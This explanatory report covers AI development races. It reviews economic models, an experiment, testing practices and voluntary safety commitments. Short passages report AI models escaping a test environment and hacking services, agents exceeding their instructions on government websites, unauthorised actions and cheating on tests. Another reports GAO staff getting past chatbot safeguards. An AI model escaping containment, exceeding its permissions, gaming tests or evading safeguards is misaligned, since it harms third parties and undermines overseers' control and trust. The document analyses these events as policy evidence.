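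Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result about the number of competitors using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger proportion on speed, and the industry as a whole becomes faster and more dangerous. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in some markets it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend part of the increase on safety. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms. The researchers conclude that merging firms can improve welfare.

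This supports monopoly less than it seems to, because the models only cover accidents on the way to one large prize. They leave out other possible concerns about a single company having the world's most powerful AI, such as how it would use that power. A common rule could reduce the pressure to race without reducing the number of companies.

The same models suggest why companies might ask for regulation. In the two-lab game, each lab would get a payoff of 49 under a rule and 40 without one. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita thinks calls for industry-wide rules may partly reflect this self-interest. But each lab would get 67.5 if the rule bound only its rival, so companies can support rules in principle and still fight over the details.

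### When a rule helps and when it doesn't

A rule can be unnecessary or even harmful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful strategy. A careless developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains.

When the prize is close and much larger than ordinary revenue, only the prize and the time needed to reach it matter. Take the prize per unit of time at the careful speed as 1. Two careful developers share it and get ½ each. Two careless ones reach it *s* times as fast but may suffer a setback, so each gets (1 − *p*) × *s*/2. Developers as a group are better off being careful when

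*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a careless developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize unless it has a setback, and gets (1 − *p*) × *s*. The careful one gets nothing. Against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless, care therefore yields ¼ on average and carelessness yields ¾ × (1 − *p*) × *s*. Care does better, and tends to spread, only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two limits for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be careful without a rule. Below 33%, they are all better off cutting corners, and a rule would only delay the benefits. Between the two limits, developers keep cutting corners although they would all be better off if everyone was careful, so a rule helps.

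With more than two developers, the upper limit rises until the range in which they police themselves disappears. One careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

Han and colleagues find that when the prize is a long way off, ordinary revenue matters more and most developers are careful. If the risk is also low, they find that encouraging more risk-taking raises welfare. A rule that suits a short race could therefore do harm in a long one, so lawmakers would need some idea of how close the prize is.

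Welfare in this model means the developers' average payoff, so the public's losses don't count. In the short race, the limits stay the same even when a setback also hurts other developers. A 20% chance of a disaster that kills bystanders would fall in the range where, by this measure, a rule does no good. Counting the public's losses would make rules worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

### Could two companies slow down without a rule?

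In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

At every moment, each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past development. The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, which is the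 rate at which disasters happen, may grow with the distance above the threshold.

A company's profits rise with its own capability at rate *α* and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Each company's profits therefore grow at *α* − *β* a year if both develop at full speed, and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both develop at speed *g*, which keeps them exactly at the threshold.

The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ* above the threshold. Suppose that both companies start at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate *r*. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *x* is then worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today. The hazard works like extra discounting, because profits may stop at any time. So for each company,

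joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. They should be willing to give it up if the hazard they avoid is at least as large.

For example, let *α* be 20% a year, *β* 10%, *r* 30% and *g* one half. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 times a company's current annual profit. Racing is worth the same if the hazard is 5% a year, so both companies are indifferent. At 3%, racing is worth 1/0.23, or about 4.3, and both prefer to race. At 7%, it is worth 1/0.27, or about 3.7, and both prefer to pace.

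This condition compares two plans that the companies follow together, so it doesn't cover what a company should do if it expects its rival to race. A full equilibrium condition would require that neither company could gain by changing its plan alone. When the leading company slows down alone, its rival's capability keeps growing, so the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth instead of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Holding back against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 10% in the example.

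| Hazard per year in the example | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

In the middle range, two companies that each expect the other to race will race, even though both would prefer to pace themselves. A common rule could change those expectations, so both companies would have good reason to welcome it.

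If the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 5%, both companies would rather race, so an agreement between them wouldn't help. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits. Nearly everyone else would find a 3% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills many people intolerable. The case for a binding law is therefore strongest when the risk is too small to deter the companies from racing but large enough to matter a great deal to the public.

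Companies can also wait too long to slow down. Once they are above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, giving up growth while the danger continues. With a hazard of 7%, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two companies which have raced for more than about eight months past the threshold would rather keep racing than pause, even though they would have been better off never passing it. Under these invented numbers, companies that would have welcomed a rule could oppose it if it came a year later.

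Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the companies don't have to slow down as much. If *g* rises from one half to 0.8, the two limits fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. But developers have internal models that outsiders don't know about, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Each company deters this by threatening to race forever if it discovers that the other has sped up.

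In the example with a 7% hazard, the threat works if the delay is less than about two years. At 6%, it works only for delays up to about ten and a half months, and at 5% it doesn't work however short the delay. Below 5%, openness doesn't help, and above 10%, pacing is possible however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten this delay. But the details that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's recent study illustrate.

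Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information increases the danger. In their model, teams choose their level of caution only once, so knowing more about a rival only helps them judge how much caution to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see a rival speed up and respond, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up. Real developers can respond too, but perhaps not near the end of a race. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race in its early stages, then set off a final dash when a player learns that its rival is about to win.

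### Rules on safety and rules on speed

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety progresses at the same speed whatever the companies do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), safety progress depends on how three labs divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the "takeoff", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

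Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces danger at every later stage, so a slower lab reaches each stage better prepared but also spends longer there. Gan's common rule sets one level of capability research for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

To compare this with racing, Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard to be worthwhile. If all three labs delay together, none falls behind the others, and the only downside is that the payoff comes a month later. That lowers its value by 0.25% at the assumed discount rate, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

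A lab that delays alone loses as much as it would under a common rule but reduces only its own third of the hazard, which triples the hazard reduction needed to justify the delay to 0.75 points. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore refuses a month of delay unless the same delay by all three labs would reduce the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

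The racing labs put 5% of their computing power into safety and complete the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. Gan also calculates the outcome if every lab must spend 25% on safety.

| Share of computing power spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A safety rule alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Adding the speed rule reduces it to 4.1%. The safety rule does less on its own partly because the labs respond by speeding up. They shift computing power from customers to capability research, raising that research's share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows.

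Similarly, labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, covers safety audits but not speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

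The model probably exaggerates this reaction. Gan assumes that labs gain nothing from serving customers and so lose nothing by diverting computing power to other uses, but real labs need the revenue. The two kinds of rule also overlap in practice. A law that forbids deployment until a developer has shown that its model is safe is a safety rule, but it also slows down any developer that can't yet show this. In the two-lab game, cutting corners and going faster were the same choice, so a single fine dealt with both.

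The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set the value of a head start to produce that share. The model adds the comparison with a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

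The common rule is also extreme. It allows labs to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a ban. Labs finish the takeoff in 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over that period. A rule that may delay the takeoff by no more than a year can lower the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best. This is about 40% of the improvement from the stricter rule, but governments might conceivably adopt it.

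One lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one company would lead its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

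Gan also asks how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from the hazard externality, the danger each lab's speed creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%, because each makes the other worse. The contest's average share is 65%, which falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Making labs pay for the danger they create would therefore leave a substantial part of the problem, as would making them share the prize.

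If every lab published its capability findings immediately, both causes would disappear in the model. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger equally for all of them. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

If a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of a head start makes labs choose to devote exactly half their computing power to capability research. They may still race, however. With a 12-month takeoff and the original value of a head start, they devote 95% to capability research, the most they can.

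A common rule to slow development helps only if safety research makes progress during the extra months. Without that progress, a slower takeoff would just expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and Gan finds that even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

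## Whether competition cuts safety work before release

Models of racing depend on assumptions about how developers respond to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple version of the race and recorded what they did.

### A race played for money

Each player ran an imaginary technology company and raced online against one stranger. Each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

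A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

| Expected earnings in a nine-round race | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
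| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A player chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the 60% and 90% versions, two careful players do much better than two careless ones, but a player can beat a rival who never plays Unsafe by doing so just once. In the 10% version, two players who always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two careful ones, so a safety rule binding both would not help them.

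Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often in the 90% version than in the 60% version. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would be related to how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 players they analysed, Unsafe made up 56% of choices after the first round in both versions, and appetite for risk did not predict how often a player chose it.

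The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe choices rose to 64% in that version, but about 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the rate of unsafe choices does not differ significantly between the three versions.

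Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for something that did explain the choices, and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest model is 0.61, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. A player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 65% chance after seeing the rival do it.

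This is the paper's best evidence about competition, but the researchers did not predict it, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. In the statistical model they had registered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the rival's effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Each choice also depends on everything both players did earlier, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the rival's last move.

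The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is statistically significant only if the model also includes the player's first move of the game. When a player's own last choice was Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler models that estimate the effect of position regardless of the players' last choices, the effect isn't significant.

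The researchers also simulated a population that copies successful strategies. The simulation reproduces the broad pattern, but it fits best when payoffs have little influence, so much of what the real players did seems to have been noise. In that best fit, a player comparing two strategies would adopt one that earned 50 units more with a probability of only 62%, where 50% would mean that payoffs made no difference.

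Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test risks that fall on others. The players were strangers with two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake, and they had no board, lawyers or reputation to consider. The experiment does make it more plausible that corner-cutting spreads when competitors can see each other doing it, and if so, visible caution may spread too.

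### Testing time at OpenAI

Nobody can run this experiment on companies, so the evidence about them comes from leaks, published documents and outside tests.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week with a new model, whereas GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and described the tests as less thorough as well as shorter. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in the same month OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk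 in that framework, which sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, according to The Decoder. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The news reports link the cuts to OpenAI's rivalry with Google, Meta and xAI. Competition is a plausible cause, but the reports don't establish it. Testers can tell that their time got shorter much more easily than they can tell why managers shortened it. The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the cuts look somewhat worse than they are. A company that releases models more often can build on its tests of the previous one, so it may need less time for each.

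### Could automation explain it?

Better tools can run the same checks in less time, and OpenAI has automated some of its testing. It has built GPT-Red, a system that attacks OpenAI's models to find weaknesses. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was also investing in using its models to test its research environments continuously against simulated attacks.

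Two other complaints in 2025 were about the tests themselves rather than their length. One was about fine-tuning, in which testers give a model extra training on a dangerous task to learn how capable a determined criminal could make it. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for its o3-mini model mentioned such a result only for GPT-4o, an older model. Faster software can't explain why a test is missing. OpenAI said that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

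The other complaint was that testers examined "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If that is true, testing checkpoints instead made little difference, but outsiders cannot check.

Automated tests also tend to find the failures that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, so the company paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had seen. Running the old tests for another month would probably not have helped, but a month of cautious trial use might have. Trial use is hard to automate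 and an obvious thing to cut when a company is in a hurry.

### Models released before their safety documents

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its safety tests and known limits. In spring 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google said it regarded the release as experimental and had already done safety testing, and it published the card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it didn't plan one because the model was not at the frontier.

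A late document means that people were using the model before outsiders could judge the tests, although the tests themselves may have been done on time. TechCrunch connected Google's missing reports with its faster pace of releases, but neither company gave competition as the reason. Writing a document takes little time compared with training a model, so carelessness or a wish to avoid scrutiny could explain the delay just as well.

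Some of these documents have also grown much longer. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 ran to about 40 pages in 2024, and its system card for Claude 4 ran to about 120 in 2025. This growth is some evidence against a general collapse in safety work, since somebody has to run the tests the documents describe. But a developer can report many tests without having much confidence in the results. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list almost every imaginable problem in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission, but it suggests that verification is not going well.

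### What outside testers get

In the summer of 2026, some independent testers complained that they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several groups often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before finishing a thorough test. The article includes no reply from the developers to these complaints.

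Axios links the squeeze on testing to the race to get models to market. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows and limited access seemed to result from companies letting testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A company with no rivals could restrict testers just as much. If Chan is right, a legal right of access would help testers even if the race continued, though companies in a race would have more reason to resist it.

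Other difficulties have little to do with deadlines. Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests. Good tests are also getting more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models would look for serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

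Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on testing just before public release. A capable model with bad aims could do harm earlier, during training or internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A longer test before public release would not have prevented this attack, because it happened during testing.

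### The GAO's test of chatbot safeguards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, that all four chatbots produced workable information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The information was not new, but GAO thought it would take weeks or months to put together without the chatbots.

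Each chatbot at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO's staff got round these safeguards with common techniques. FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that one company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts. The company told GAO that its chatbot had given harmless answers to a third, refused a third and tried to steer the user towards something less harmful in the remaining third. That is a respectable record with a casual user, but someone planning an attack can keep trying.

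All four companies said their products had improved since the test. They generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that no technology can stop every misuse. Anthropic objected to how GAO compared the models and said it designs its safeguards in layers because it assumes any single one can fail.

The test is fairly strong evidence of unsafe deployment, because the companies already knew about this risk and ordinary methods got past their safeguards. It isn't evidence that competition was the cause. GAO tried one scenario on each chatbot and did not investigate how long each company had worked on its safeguards, or what it would have done without rivals. Kevin Walsh, who presented the results for GAO, said that current technology can't work out the motive behind a question. If so, even a company that had no rivals and took its time might have failed,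 though it would have been free to delay release until it had better safeguards.

### Delays and pauses

Developers sometimes hold back despite competition. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019, saying it needed more time for safety tests. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a mistake would have been permanent. OpenAI released it the following month. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and an executive called the release "deliberately more conservative".

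A larger test came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed development over hacking risks before. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned training run.

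Other research, training and customer products continued, so this was far from a complete halt. But OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This suggests that the company did not care only about speed.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI slowed down only after its own models had attacked other companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests. The slowdown did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI had announced the model by early September, when Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Outsiders could not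 tell whether the delay was long enough to fix the problem.

Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described some of the doubts about OpenAI's training pause. Online commentators asked how anyone outside the company could verify its improvements. Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. These suspicions are hard to disprove because a company pausing for safety looks much the same from outside as one pausing to repair a failed run.

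Liu also pointed out that OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it paused. Its revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. If falling behind reliably made companies cut safety work, OpenAI would be expected to have done so then, but it slowed down instead. One case can't refute the general idea, particularly since a company can trail in revenue while leading in technology.

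Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's caution either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said the safeguards in its own 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right, but it was also considering its rivals. In February it had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause in some circumstances, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The withdrawal comes closer than any of the testing complaints to showing that competition affects safety decisions, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. However, the commitment was about future conduct, and Anthropic did delay a training run on safety grounds that November.

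On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A second pause within three months makes it harder to dismiss the first as a publicity stunt.

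### Competition that rewards safety

Companies compete for staff as well as customers, and a reputation for recklessness can slow a company down when skilled people are scarce and many of them care about safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests a year earlier.

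Customers have some influence too. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments will want one that doesn't send money to the wrong account, and it can switch to a more reliable supplier. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do the safety work that also makes their products dependable. This reason is much weaker for dangers to people other than the customer. The bank, for example, loses nothing directly if somebody else uses the same model to plan an attack.

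Customers' demands can even make safety work harder. Some businesses insist that their AI supplier keep none of their data, which makes it difficult for the supplier to notice a pattern of abuse. OpenAI said in August that its safeguards had to work for customers with the strictest privacy requirements, and previewed a system that looks for serious abuse without letting its staff read customers' content. Another developer could win those customers without building such a system by offering them less monitoring.

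## Voluntary commitments in place of law

Governments often ask companies for promises while lawmakers decide what to require. Seven AI companies made such promises to the White House in July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until three years later.

No authority can enforce a voluntary commitment as such. Companies keep one because they want to, or because they would lose customers, staff or a government's goodwill if they broke it.

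### What would make a promise hold

The earlier example of two labs racing for a prize gives a rough idea of how large that cost has to be. A lab there gained up to 18.5 by cutting corners. Suppose both labs promise to be careful, and a lab that outsiders catch breaking its promise loses reputation worth *R*. If they catch a breach with probability *d*, the promise holds when

*d* × *R* > 18.5

If every breach comes to light, a loss of 19 is enough to deter a breach. If outsiders notice only one breach in four, the loss has to exceed 74, which is more than the 49 that a careful lab can expect from the whole race. Outside checks raise *d*, the chance that outsiders notice a breach. Clear wording does too, because nobody can catch a company breaking a promise that could mean several things.

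The promise also has to cover every serious rival. If a rival has promised nothing and cuts corners, a lab gets 22.5 by being careful and 40 by cutting corners too. The lab can get the extra 17.5 openly by announcing that circumstances have changed and withdrawing its promise, which it couldn't do with a law. Withdrawing will probably harm its reputation less than a secret breach would.

### The White House commitments of 2023

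Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made images and sound, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

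Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

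Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made content, but many companies met that promise automatically because they made no image or sound models.

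These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but says little about it, since details could help a thief, would still score zero. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody can tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without making them.

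Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on how the White House designed the commitments. It set up no way to monitor them, and much of the wording was vague. For example, companies committed to "advancing privacy", and it is hard to imagine what would break that promise.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Twenty companies signed them, including three from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

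That is a promise to stop, which the 2023 commitments did not contain. But the companies set their own thresholds, and the text they signed, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), qualifies some duties with the words "as appropriate". Eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document is about the easiest promise for outsiders to check, so this failure came from the lack of a penalty for breaking the promise rather than from poor monitoring.

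*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against much older ones. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that matched its best peers would have scored 75%. Banks and nuclear operators worked out how to run internal audits and risk committees long ago, yet seven of the 12 AI companies scored zero on internal audit.

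Nine companies also scored zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways the company had not anticipated in its tests, which suggests that this omission matters.

Stelling and colleagues scored written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would score poorly. But if a framework is too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company has followed it, it can't reassure rivals.

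### Clauses about rivals

Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to its competitors' actions. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than its rival's.

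Anthropic's policy before 2026 had a similar clause. If competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that the extra risk it caused would be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a deployment by how little risk the deployment added relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat.

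The reasoning is fairly good when applied to misuse. A criminal who can already use one unguarded model gains little from a second, so strict safeguards on another model protect few people. This resembles the coordination game, in which a second careless lab adds no danger. But the reasoning assumes that the two models are equally capable and that the rival will not fix its safeguards soon.

The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because every company with weak containment adds its own chance of an escape. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, how well other developers contained their own models made no difference to the victim.

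These clauses could also let standards slip gradually. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for every company that measures itself against it. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 80%. The developer relaxes its own to 85%, which is still more protective than its rival's. A third company that compares itself with the first now has a lower standard to meet.

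On the other hand, a threat to relax safety standards might keep a rival careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies hold back because each would race if it caught the other racing. This works only if the rival knows exactly what would trigger the response. OpenAI decides for itself whether the risks have changed, and says only that it "may" adjust, so its clause is a poor deterrent. Its promise to announce any change is more useful, because outsiders would at least learn when the standard has fallen.

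### How the promises changed

Stelling and colleagues compared versions of two frameworks that changed while they were working.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts test its safeguards | xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May" notify law enforcement |
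| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example | Same threshold, without a number or dates |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three internal bodies that review safety | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a company might learn that a number it chose was meaningless, or reorganise its committees. But neither company gave clear reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they were correcting mistakes or backing away from their commitments.

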